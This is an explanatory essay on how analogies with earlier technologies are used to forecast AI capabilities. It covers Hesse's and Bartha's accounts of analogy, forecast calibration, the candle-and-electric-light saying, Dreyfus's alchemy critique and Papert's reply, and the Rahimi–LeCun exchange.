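# Analogies between AI and earlier technologies in forecasts of what machines will do

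## How an argument from an earlier technology works

Writers forecasting what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do often compare AI research with older technologies, such as the candle and the electric lamp, alchemy, the aeroplane, the Moon rocket, nuclear energy, the driverless car and electrification. Some conclude that machines will soon match human abilities, others that this is far off or that the present route does not lead there. These comparisons are attractive because human-level AI, meaning AI that can do what people can do across most intellectual work, has no precedent, while the history of technology has many examples of things that somebody once called impossible or imminent.

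An analogy here is an argument that because two things are alike in some respects, what was true of one will be true of the other. For example, someone might argue that because engineers built aeroplanes after birds showed that flight was possible, they will also build machines as intelligent as people, since brains show that intelligence is possible.

In this analogy, flight is the source, the earlier technology one reasons from, and AI is the target, the thing one reasons about. The shared feature is a working example in nature, birds for flight and brains for AI. The inferred feature is the engineers' success, which is known for flight and inferred for AI. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that engineers succeed where nature has a working example. Without that premise, the facts about birds and brains don't support the conclusion about AI.

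### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns in 1966, a layout that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) adopts. The flight analogy looks like this:

| | Source: flight | Target: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Birds fly | Brains think |
| Known likeness | Birds obey physical law | Brains obey physical law |
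| Inferred likeness | Engineers built flying machines | Engineers will build thinking machines |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and the relations down a column vertical. Disputes about analogies tend to concern horizontal relations, such as whether a brain is really like a bird, but Hesse's requirements cover vertical relations too. The two things must share observable properties. The features of the source must be causally related, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. And the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so for Hesse the analogy became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved.

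The requirement of a known causal link between the observed similarities and the predicted one is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he inferred that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the thirteenth, but the argument was still good, and he ended it by calling for an experiment to test it.

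The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a looser test in 2010. It requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred, which he calls prior association. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it, which he calls potential for generalization. Applied to the flight analogy, the test raises the awkward question of what birds contributed to the aeroplane. Perhaps they only proved that a body heavier than air can stay up. That connection extends easily to brains, but only as a proof of possibility. Or perhaps engineers learned from birds how to build a wing. In that case the analogy is more ambitious, and it depends on whether AI researchers can learn something comparable from brains or get it elsewhere.

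Counting similarities can't show that an analogy is sound, because there is no definite set of properties to count and the person who draws up the list usually wants a particular answer. John Stuart Mill relied on such a count when he thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the probability that they agree in a further one is 0.9. Some similarities are also irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal scheme exists. Each analogy therefore has to be judged on facts about its own source and target.

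In its strongest form, the unstated premise is that engineers match every feat of which nature contains a working example. Anyone who knew that could apply it directly to brains, and the aeroplane would be superfluous. A weaker form is what the computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell called a determination rule. Under this rule, whether nature contains a working example of a feat determines whether engineers match it, so either every feat with a natural example gets matched or none does. The aeroplane is then useful, because a single success is enough to establish that all of them get matched. Yet this rule is hard to believe too, at least with a deadline attached, since the Sun runs on nuclear fusion and no fusion plant supplies a grid. Cost, materials, theory and demand presumably matter as well. With used cars, one can come close to a full list of what determines the price (make,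 year, mileage and so on), and two cars that match on the whole list should sell for the same amount, but nobody has such a list for inventions.

Philosophers point out that people who call an idea "plausible" may mean either that it deserves to be taken seriously or that it has a particular degree of probability. Even a good analogy may establish only the first. Charles Darwin thought that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", enough to make it worth testing against the facts. The analogy between birds and aeroplanes can likewise give a reason to take human-level AI seriously, but it does not supply a figure such as a 50% chance by 2035.

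### Four conclusions that people run together

"AI will match people" can mean at least four things, and an analogy that supports one of them may be useless for the rest:

- **Possibility:** human-level AI can exist.
- **Method:** present methods can reach it.
- **Date:** it will arrive by a stated year.
- **Impact:** once it arrives, it will quickly change the world.

Alan Turing gave an argument for possibility in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951. According to Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, Turing held that if real brains are a sort of machine, then a digital computer, suitably programmed, will behave like a brain. He was clear that no existing computer or program could be described this way. His argument doesn't specify how to program such a computer or when one will exist. Even its support for possibility depends on a further premise, that a digital computer can compute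 whatever obeys physical law. This is not obvious, so a sceptic could agree with Turing that brains obey physical law and still reject his conclusion.

Sceptics as well can mistake the limits of one method for the limits of thinking machines in general. In the same year the American physicist Louis Ridenour estimated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need "a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara to operate it", and the rest of the falls to cool it. His estimate would apply to thinking machines in general only if builders had kept using vacuum tubes, but they switched to other components.

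The flight analogy is weakest at predicting dates. Even if AI does follow the aeroplane, the length of the wait depends on when one starts counting. Powered flight took many thousands of years from the first person who wanted to fly, but about ten from the gliders of the 1890s. The analogy gives no reason to prefer either starting point, or to match the present state of AI to a particular moment in the history of flight. Even a correct date for a working machine would not tell us when it would affect the economy, since a machine can work well for decades before it does.

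### What analogies did in early writing about AI

Ridenour's estimate comes from *Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of how two magazines presented the subject between 1950 and 1975. Natale and Ballatore (2017) drew 1,240 articles from the index of *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, and closely read roughly 100 from each. They found three recurring patterns: writers described computers with words borrowed from biology and psychology, treated present shortcomings as problems that would soon be fixed, and argued constantly about whether a thinking machine was possible.

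The borrowed words carried unwarranted associations. A 1971 item in *New Scientist* about a robot with a sense of touch bore the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". An earlier historian, C. Dianne Martin, largely blamed journalists for this, but Natale and Ballatore disagree because leading researchers made many of the same claims in the same pages. They also find that sceptics were active from at least the early 1960s, well before the loss of funding in the 1970s, so the familiar story of hype followed by disillusion is incomplete. Natale and Ballatore deliberately set aside whether each claim was true, which suits a history of beliefs but means that the patterns they describe are not evidence that the forecasts were bad.

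Some uses of analogy do not need a close likeness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that private firms lead AI development. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because governments once discussed equally bold ones.

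This is a fair defence of using analogy to guide policy, where it is useful to learn that a nuclear institution would fail for AI. It does not extend to forecasting. Someone who predicts that human-level AI will arrive suddenly because nuclear energy did is relying on the two being alike in whatever made nuclear energy arrive suddenly. Hatz also relays the worry that nuclear history is a single case, which applies to both uses.

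### From likeness to probability

A forecaster can avoid relying on a single earlier case by collecting more of them. A reference class is a set of past cases to which the forecaster assigns the new one, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that set. If 3 of 12 technologies in a class went from first demonstration to dependable use within twenty years, the base rate is 25%. The calculation can be refined, as a later section shows, but the choice of class matters more. AI could be classed as an attempt to copy a feat of nature, as an invention that some experts have ruled out, or as a project whose backers have promised success within a couple of decades. We have no reason to expect these three classes to have the same base rate.

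Some classes of past cases give misleading base rates because the cases were picked by how they turned out. This distortion is called a selection effect. For example, lists of experts who scoffed at an invention mostly contain inventions that later worked, because few people remember an expert who rightly scoffed at a device that never did. The experts on such a list will have been wrong close to 100% of the time, however often scoffing experts are wrong in general.

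If forecasts include probabilities, one can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose an enthusiast gives a 90% chance to each of twenty claims of the form "a machine will do this by 2030". With good calibration, about eighteen would come true. If only twelve do, the rate is 60%, well below the stated 90%.

Suppose that a sceptic gives each of twenty other claims of the same kind a 10% chance, and eight come true. Good calibration would mean about two. The sceptic was 90% sure that each claim would fail, but only twelve did. The two records are equally bad. Both forecasters were overconfident, meaning that they were more certain than the evidence or their record supports. In public argument, people tend to apply the word to enthusiasts, but saying flatly that something will never happen takes as much certainty as saying flatly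 that it will happen soon.

Underestimation means forecasting less capability, or a later date, than what occurs. It is different from overconfidence, though the sceptic in the example showed both. A more cautious sceptic who gave one claim a 40% chance and saw it come true would have underestimated slightly but shown no sign of overconfidence. An enthusiast can also underestimate, by predicting that something will arrive in 2040 when it arrives in 2030.

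One failed forecast made with 90% confidence shows almost nothing, since a well-calibrated forecaster gets one in ten of these wrong. Twelve or fewer correct out of twenty is much stronger evidence of overconfidence. If each claim really had a 90% chance and the outcomes were independent, a record that poor would turn up about once in 2,400 tries. The outcomes of AI forecasts may not be independent, because a single advance can settle a dozen claims at once, so real records are weaker evidence than their length suggests. Some forecasts, read literally, claim certainty, and a single miss among any number of them is enough to refute that confidence. In 1964, for example, a contributor to *New Scientist* wrote that computer control of traffic in busy city districts would "without doubt" be in operation within twenty years.

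### Four questions for each case

Two Harvard historians, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, did much to establish the habit of testing an analogy before relying on it. They wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials who, under pressure, used the first historical parallel that came to mind. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes their routine. Officials first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they merely presume. When someone offers an analogy, they write down the likenesses and the differences; May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. They put odds on what they expect. They also ask what new evidence would change a presumption, a step Neustadt and May called Alexander's Question.

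Their success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy's advisers examined the parallels with Pearl Harbor, Suez and Berlin and dropped the less helpful ones. Donato grants that it would be simplistic to credit this habit with defusing the crisis. The more modest case for the routine is that it makes people state a judgement they would otherwise leave unstated. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* observes that anyone who compares Ukraine to Czechoslovakia in 1938 is deciding that the differences are unimportant, including the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. That decision is much harder to defend openly than the claim that this is another Munich.

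For analogies between AI and earlier technologies, the routine comes down to four questions, which the sections on individual technologies put to each case:

1. Is the history right?
2. Does the shared feature bear on the conclusion?
3. Which differences matter?
4. What observation would count against the analogy?

The first question is whether the history is accurate, because much of it is folklore. If the earlier technology never behaved as the story says, it can't support a claim about AI. The second question is whether the argument has what Bartha calls a prior association, asked separately for claims about possibility, method, date and impact.

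Differences need the same scrutiny as likenesses. Several scientists who spoke on the BBC around 1950 argued that computers could not think because their basic operations are so simple. The mathematician Douglas Hartree stressed that the machine follows its instructions "literally and blindly". This is a real difference from how thinking feels to a person, but Hartree had no reason to think that it mattered. Jones points out that hardly anyone then knew how brains worked, and a similar account of the brain's elementary processes might have made thought look just as unlikely.

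The last question is Alexander's, and users of analogies skip it most often. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester University, did give something to check in a 1956 talk. He noted that people learning a task sometimes stop making errors all at once, as if something had dawned on them, whereas the learning machines of his day improved little by little. Jones objects that plenty of human learning is gradual too, such as learning the genders of French nouns. Still, an experimenter could look for the difference Mays described, and a machine whose errors fell suddenly would have been evidence against his claim.

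## Candles, coloured glass and electric light

One analogy compares early computers to candles behind coloured glass. Its author, date and original wording are unknown, so its meaning depends on how the reader completes it.

Suppose people who know nothing about electricity see a control panel with glowing red and green lamps. They build a wooden replica with candles behind coloured glass in place of the lamps. It looks right from across the room, but it controls nothing, and brighter candles would not change that. Completed this way, the analogy implies that AI researchers copy what intelligence looks like from outside without knowing how it works.

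Or suppose the goal is a colour screen. A liquid-crystal display makes its picture by shining white light through millions of tiny red, green and blue filters and dimming each one separately. Candles behind coloured glass are a sound start, but they are much too large, too dim and too slow to control. On this reading of the comparison, early computers had the right kind of parts, but the parts were far too weak.

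These two versions support opposite forecasts. If researchers are copying a surface, more computing power won't help them, but if their parts are too weak, it may be most of what they need. Without a source, we can't tell which version is the original, though the copying version resembles an argument we can attribute.

### The argument from ignorance of the brain

Leon Harmon, the technician who built John von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, often lectured on the contrast between human and mechanical thinking. The computer scientist Theo Pavlidis (2010), who knew Harmon, writes on the same theme. He thinks computer circuits resemble nerve cells only superficially. Even a real resemblance between the parts would not help much, he argues, because intelligence comes from how the cells are organised, and we know too little about that.

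Pavlidis (2002) had made a similar case in *Computers versus Humans* against neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He wrote that calling such a network a model of the brain makes as much sense as calling a table a model of a dog because both have four legs. He also asked how anyone would modify a model of the human brain to get the brain of a dog, which cannot learn chess or poetry, and reported that nobody had an answer. He added that people had compared the brain with the latest technology before, with irrigation networks in the 16th century and with telephone exchanges early in the 20th.

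These are good objections to the claim that neural networks work as brains do. But Pavlidis also drew a conclusion about what machines would be able to do, which required a further premise. He stated it in *Why Machine Intelligence is so Hard*, an abstract for lectures he gave in 2008. He argued that human intelligence relies on processes we understand poorly, so progress comes only when someone reduces a task to "an engineering description", which is slow and hard.

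He applied this reasoning to face recognition in 2002, when he called it an unlikely problem for computers to solve. He argued that engineers had needed over forty years to build acceptable machines for reading text, that telling faces apart is much harder, and that people have special neural circuitry for it. The systems of the day gave him good evidence. He quoted the American Civil Liberties Union's verdict that the one on trial at Palm Beach airport was less accurate than a coin toss. He also noted that researchers had tested their systems on small, varied and cooperative groups, often their own colleagues, and never on a crowd of people who looked alike, such as young blond men with beards.

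Today people unlock their phones with their faces. Pavlidis seems to have described the systems of 2002 fairly, and he allowed that machines might recognise faces in principle, but he clearly underestimated the technology in his forecast.

### What language models refute

Language models test the premise on many more tasks. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody gave it an engineering description of translating or programming, and its designers had no theory of human thought to build into it. Language models are a kind of deep-learning program. Logos con carne's *Brains Are Not Computers* (2020) quotes the biologist Matthew Cobb, who wrote that the designers of deep-learning programs cannot at root explain the programs'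 "amazing properties".

If Pavlidis's premise were right, these programs should not be able to translate or write working code. They do both, so the premise is false as a general rule.

A defender could reply that "predict the next word" is itself an engineering description, since a computer can score every prediction numerically. Pavlidis (2010) stated his condition more broadly in a workshop handout, saying that computers can deal only with tasks people can express in mathematical terms, and word prediction meets that condition too. But the same short description served for translation, programming and much else, and nobody had to work out how a translator thinks. If such a description is enough, the premise is useless for forecasting, because ignorance of how people think was never a reason to expect slow progress.

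Copying worked here but fails for the wooden control panel because the people with the candles reproduced only how the lamps look. If they had also needed each lamp to light up whenever the matching lamp on the original did, whichever switches someone pressed, they would have had to build something that does much of what the original panel does, by whatever means. Predicting text is more like this second task. A program can memorise the answers to sums it has seen, but to predict the answers to new ones reliably it has to get the arithmetic right.

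Much of the sceptical argument still holds. A copy that matches the original on every switch setting anyone has tried may still go wrong on the next one, and a language model may likewise fail on problems unlike those in its training. Its success also doesn't show that it learns as people do. Pavlidis pointed out in the same handout that computers needed thousands of samples of each letter to learn an alphabet, while people need fewer than ten. The difference remains with language models, which train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. So a machine that matches people at one task may lack the other abilities that a person who can do that task would have.

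It is also unclear whether the same recipe will work for every ability. In *The Challenge of General Machine Vision*, Pavlidis (2014) predicted that nobody would solve the general problem of machine vision "any time soon". One of his reasons was the lack of good models of how human vision works. This assumes that people must understand an ability before they can build a machine that has it, a premise that language models undermine. Another reason was that researchers were treating successful examples as proof of general progress. That warning still applies to anyone who concludes from a list of things language models do well that they will soon do everything.

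### When the parts really are too weak

Optical character recognition, from Pavlidis's own field, is a good example of the other version of the candle comparison. It turns an image of printed text into text that a computer can edit and search. Good products reached the market around 1990. Engineers had known the algorithms in them much earlier, but the hardware to run them had been too expensive. In the 1970s, when organisations badly wanted their archives in electronic form, they paid people to convert them by hand, and much of the demand had gone by the time the machines were good enough.

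Computer chess has a similar history. Early programmers tried to imitate how people play. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, the creator of Unix, abandoned this approach and built Belle, a minicomputer with special hardware that generated moves very fast. Belle considered every possible combination six moves ahead and beat all the other programs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without playing the way people do. It could evaluate up to 200 million positions a second. Pavlidis thought it was only a matter of time before computers dominated chess once programmers took Thompson's approach. He credited Kasparov's defeat to the people who built Deep Blue, including a grandmaster.

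In both cases engineers already had a method and could say what faster hardware would add to it. The claim that lack of computing power is all that prevents human-level AI needs a similarly definite reason, such as an estimate of the computing power needed to do what the brain does. The section on birds and aeroplanes examines such estimates.

With neural networks it was harder to tell weak parts from a bad method. Pavlidis's technical objection in 2002 concerned features, the measurements a program uses to classify things, such as height and weight when predicting heart attacks. Usually nobody knows which features matter, so one can "play it safe" by using all of them, such as all 600 dots in a 20-by-30 image of a letter. But with so many features, a program can find a dividing line that happens to fit its examples and fails on new ones, unless the examples greatly outnumber the quantities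 the program can adjust. Advocates of neural networks answered that enough examples would solve the problem. Pavlidis replied that a "large enough" number was often more than a project could manage, and concluded that there was "no escaping the need to understand the nature of the problem".

That conclusion goes further than his argument. A shortage of examples is a resource limit that can ease. Developers later had vastly more data and computing power, and they trained networks that learned useful features without having them specified by hand. Greater scale therefore made up for some of what had looked like missing understanding, though researchers also redesigned the networks along the way.

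### Did electric light come from better candles?

According to a related saying, the electric light did not come from the continuous improvement of candles. Collections of quotations often credit it to the American management writer Oren Harari, but they are weak evidence of who said it first. Applied to AI, the saying suggests that developers will not reach human-level AI by improving their present models and will need a new method. The same idea appears later in the analogies with ladders and Moon rockets.

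The saying is literally true as history. *History of the Incandescent Lamp* traces the lamp back to early experiments with electricity, none of which had anything to do with candle-making. In about 1650 Otto von Guericke generated electricity by turning a ball of sulphur on a shaft while a hand pressed lightly against it. Some sixty years later Francis Hawksbee built a similar machine with a hollow glass globe and removed the air from it, as lamp makers later did with their bulbs. *Early Incandescent Lamps*, a collector's history on lampes-et-tubes.info, suggests starting in 1800, when Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery.

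Yet the electric lamp did come from continuous improvement, though not of candles. The same collector describes many steps between Volta's battery and a practical lamp, some very small. Thomas Edison's work in the late 1870s did not come from a single insight either. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison’s Light* reports that his Menlo Park laboratory left dozens of notebooks and hundreds of drawings and sketches. Manufacturers improved the lamp further in the early 20th century by replacing his carbon filaments with tungsten ones.

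In 1800, a candle maker and an electrical experimenter could both expect decades of small improvements, but only the experimenter's line of work led to the electric lamp. The saying gives no way to tell at the time which kind of work one is doing. A sceptic who applies it to language models assumes the point in dispute, that they are like candles. An enthusiast could just as easily assume that they are like Edison's first lamps, which needed better filaments but no new principle.

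Another problem with using the saying as an argument about capability is that candles could match the brightness of early electric light. Edison's standard early lamp gave about as much light as sixteen candles. Electric light replaced candles because it was more convenient and safer than a naked flame, and eventually much cheaper. This history is good evidence that a new technology can displace an old one, but not that the old one could never have reached a given level of performance. A new kind of AI might displace language models in the same way, even if language models could have reached human level at greater expense.

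To show that present models are like candles, a sceptic would have to find an important ability that stays the same as developers enlarge and improve the models. Steady gains in abilities that sceptics had chosen in advance would count against the comparison.

### An imitation or the real thing?

Some sceptics would dismiss any such gains as better imitation. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can’t*, reports a common view that when a computer does something that would take a person thought, the result is "merely a superficial imitation of human intelligence".

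The word "artificial" can describe either a real thing or an imitation. In an essay for the 1988 *Daedalus* issue *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Robert Sokolowski contrasted artificial light, which is real light that one can read by, with artificial flowers, which are only paper or silk. The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). A simulated diamond is a fake, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. Haugeland thought that AI researchers were trying to manufacture real intelligence, as factories make synthetic diamonds.

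We can sort these cases easily because we know what makes something light, a flower or a diamond. A diamond, for example, is carbon with a particular crystal structure, wherever it formed. People do not agree on what makes something intelligent. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, a machine that solves them is intelligent, just as an electric lamp gives real light. If intelligence also requires conscious experience, the same machine might only imitate it, as a silk flower imitates a real one, and no test of the machine's performance would settle the question.

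Most forecasts about AI are claims about what it will be able to do, and for these an imitation may be good enough unless it fails at a task where the real thing would succeed. Cubic zirconia, a common substitute for diamond, can replace it in a ring but is too soft for drill bits, for which manufacturers use synthetic diamonds. The complaint that AI only imitates intelligence therefore bears on a forecast once someone names a task at which the imitation will fail. Pavlidis named face recognition, and because he named a task, people could later see that he was wrong.

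## Alchemy: work without a theory

Decades before Pavlidis wrote about face recognition, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also named tasks that he expected would be hard for computers. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who kept trying to turn lead into gold because they had once succeeded at something easier. He thought the researchers had a false theory of thought. In 2017 a machine-learning researcher called his own field alchemy too, but because he thought his colleagues were building things that worked without understanding why.

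### The predictions that provoked Dreyfus

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He had prepared the address with his colleague Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon added a broader prediction in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*.

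| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | 1967 | Hard to judge without an agreed standard |
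| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Machines will be able to do any work that a person can do | 1985 | Missed |

The chess prediction was off by thirty years. According to AGIRecord, an online list of AI predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level. Simon also said in 1957 that machines would handle the whole range of problems that people do "in a visible future". He gave no date, so there is no deadline to check this prediction against, but Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that future still some distance away.

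Simon and Newell had reasons for their confidence. Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1958 the three wrote that programs needed only moderate improvement to reach the goals for theorems and music.

RAND, a research organisation in California, wanted an evaluation of its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there.

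### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus began with a pattern he saw across AI research, in which a dramatic early success was followed by unexpected difficulties. In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a board of 36 squares. Dreyfus thought the only progress in the next nine years was that machines could now play badly on a full board. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

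In translation, researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that converted a text word by word. Five American government agencies then spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, but no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. They had not done so by 1965. The fourth area Dreyfus examined was pattern recognition, such as reading printed letters, but by his own account it had no easy early successes.

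To explain AI's run of disappointments, Dreyfus looked at how people solve the same problems. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who begins by noticing that his opponent's rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player can't have found the rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus concluded that a vague awareness of the whole board, which he called fringe consciousness, had drawn the player's attention to it. He thought people also have two other abilities that programs lack. They can tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and they can leave a meaning ambiguous until they need to settle it.

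He next argued that digital computers could not have these abilities, because they work in discrete, unambiguous steps. In chess, for example, whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. A program with a simplified definition of danger will play crudely, but he thought a complete definition would be circular, because the program would have to know whether the other pieces were in danger before it could decide about any one of them.

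This led him to sort intelligent activities into four types:

- **Rote association**, such as word-for-word translation, which computers can do.
- **Simple formal problems**, such as noughts and crosses or checkers, which computers can also do.
- **Complex formal problems**, such as chess and go, whose rules are explicit but whose possibilities are too many to list. Computers can handle these only to a small extent.
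- **Informal activities**, such as understanding ordinary language, which digital computers cannot do.

On this view, the early successes came from the easy types, and researchers mistook them for first steps towards the hard ones, like someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that significant further progress would need an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example.

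The paper mentions alchemy only at the end and uses it in two ways. The first is as an example of a misleading success. Alchemists could get mercury from what looked like dirt, which encouraged them to keep trying to make gold. The "dirt" was presumably cinnabar, an ore that releases mercury when heated. The mercury was already in the ore, so extracting it was no evidence that one metal could become another.

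Dreyfus also used alchemy to answer a common argument for optimism. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 anthology of AI papers, had written that nobody had produced any evidence of an insurmountable hurdle between their programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a 15th-century alchemist's defence of the search for the philosopher's stone. The parody works because the alchemist could truthfully have said that he knew of no obstacle, yet he would never have made gold by his methods. But the parody gives no reason to think that AI faces an obstacle. For that, Dreyfus relied on the record of stagnation and on his account of human thought.

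He thought the goal of building intelligent machines might be reachable, but that AI researchers might be pursuing it the wrong way. He pointed out that people did eventually turn another metal into gold, after they had given up alchemy and learned to work on the atomic nucleus.

### Mac Hack and the claim about chess

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Dreyfus also taught, replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong almost everywhere and of mistaking the difficulties of particular programs for limits on all possible programs.

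Papert also described, with open delight, a chess game he had arranged. In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with one comment, a phrase from Dreyfus's paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

He was right about that sentence, which describes the programs of 1965 and mentions that Simon's deadline was two years away. But other passages of his paper make predictions. He wrote that trying to give chess programs a human way of evaluating positions was doomed to failure, and that significant developments in problems of this type would have to wait for a different sort of computer. He was less sure in one passage, where he admitted that he did not know how complete a definition of danger a program would need to play good chess. So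 Dreyfus forecast that digital computers would not get much better at chess, though he never said that no machine could play it.

Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If it didn't count because it was not a world champion, Dreyfus had no grounds to call researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary human ability. If it did count, Dreyfus had misjudged the limit of what programs could do, and his way of locating that limit was unreliable. This argument is better than the program's one win against an amateur, which is weak evidence of how far chess programs would go.

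Papert also attacked Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers a program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. A checkers player has about seven legal moves on average, so looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80 quadrillion, which would take some 2,500 years at a million sequences a second. Dreyfus may only have meant "up to twenty", but then the same is true of chess. Chess possibilities multiply faster, with about thirty legal moves on average, but a program has to be selective in both games, so the difference is one of degree.

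Papert complained that Dreyfus never considered whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the machines of the 1950s had failed. Even when a finite machine could do a task, a project can fail because nobody yet knows how to do it, because it costs too much or because too few skilled people are working on it. Dreyfus had inferred a limit on all digital computers from small projects on slow machines, which could easily have failed for those reasons.

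In 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a machine would read a whole printed page at a glance, and Dreyfus later listed this among the broken promises. Papert replied that the difficulty was making such a machine cheaper than human transcribers. Pavlidis's history of optical character recognition largely supports Papert, since engineers had the algorithms well before they could afford the hardware. But Dreyfus was right that the forecast had failed, because good products reached the market about thirty years after its deadline.

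### Right about the programs, wrong about the computers

Dreyfus, an outsider, was right to doubt that Simon and Newell's predictions would come true on time, when leading researchers expected quick success. He also identified real weaknesses in programs that follow hand-written rules, which kept struggling with ambiguity and context for decades.

Dreyfus's longer-range forecast failed. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, a method Dreyfus thought hopeless for chess. Searching also avoided the circularity Dreyfus described, because a program doesn't need a complete definition of danger if it can look a few moves ahead and check whether it loses the piece.

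Wollowski (2024) judged in *Alchemy and AI*, a set of teaching slides, that neural networks now outperform people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all except problem solving. This is debatable for translation, and the exception has since weakened as language models have learned to solve hard mathematical problems. Wollowski also notes that AlphaGo Zero, a go-playing program, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions. Its network also suggests promising moves, so the program doesn't have to examine every one. This is close to the ability Dreyfus described in the chess player who noticed the undefended rook.

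Dreyfus correctly saw that the programs he criticized lacked something, but he was wrong that digital computers could never supply it. He argued that a digital computer by definition cannot tolerate ambiguity. He also quoted with approval a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that engineers might design a computer to work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. That fairly describes a neural network, so a defender could say that neural networks are the different sort of computer Dreyfus asked for, but developers run them on digital computers. Dreyfus was also overconfident when he wrote that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

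### Machine learning as alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers were relying on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly. Hutson, in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, reported his charge that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another.

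Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected at once. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only after they have become useful.

LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous, because a similar attitude had once led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years. No theorem guaranteed that training a network would end at a good solution, so many researchers preferred methods that had such guarantees, even though neural networks often worked better. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

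In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded much of this. He agreed that alchemical approaches were important and said that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts like LeCun knew by intuition. He was not predicting that machine learning would fail.

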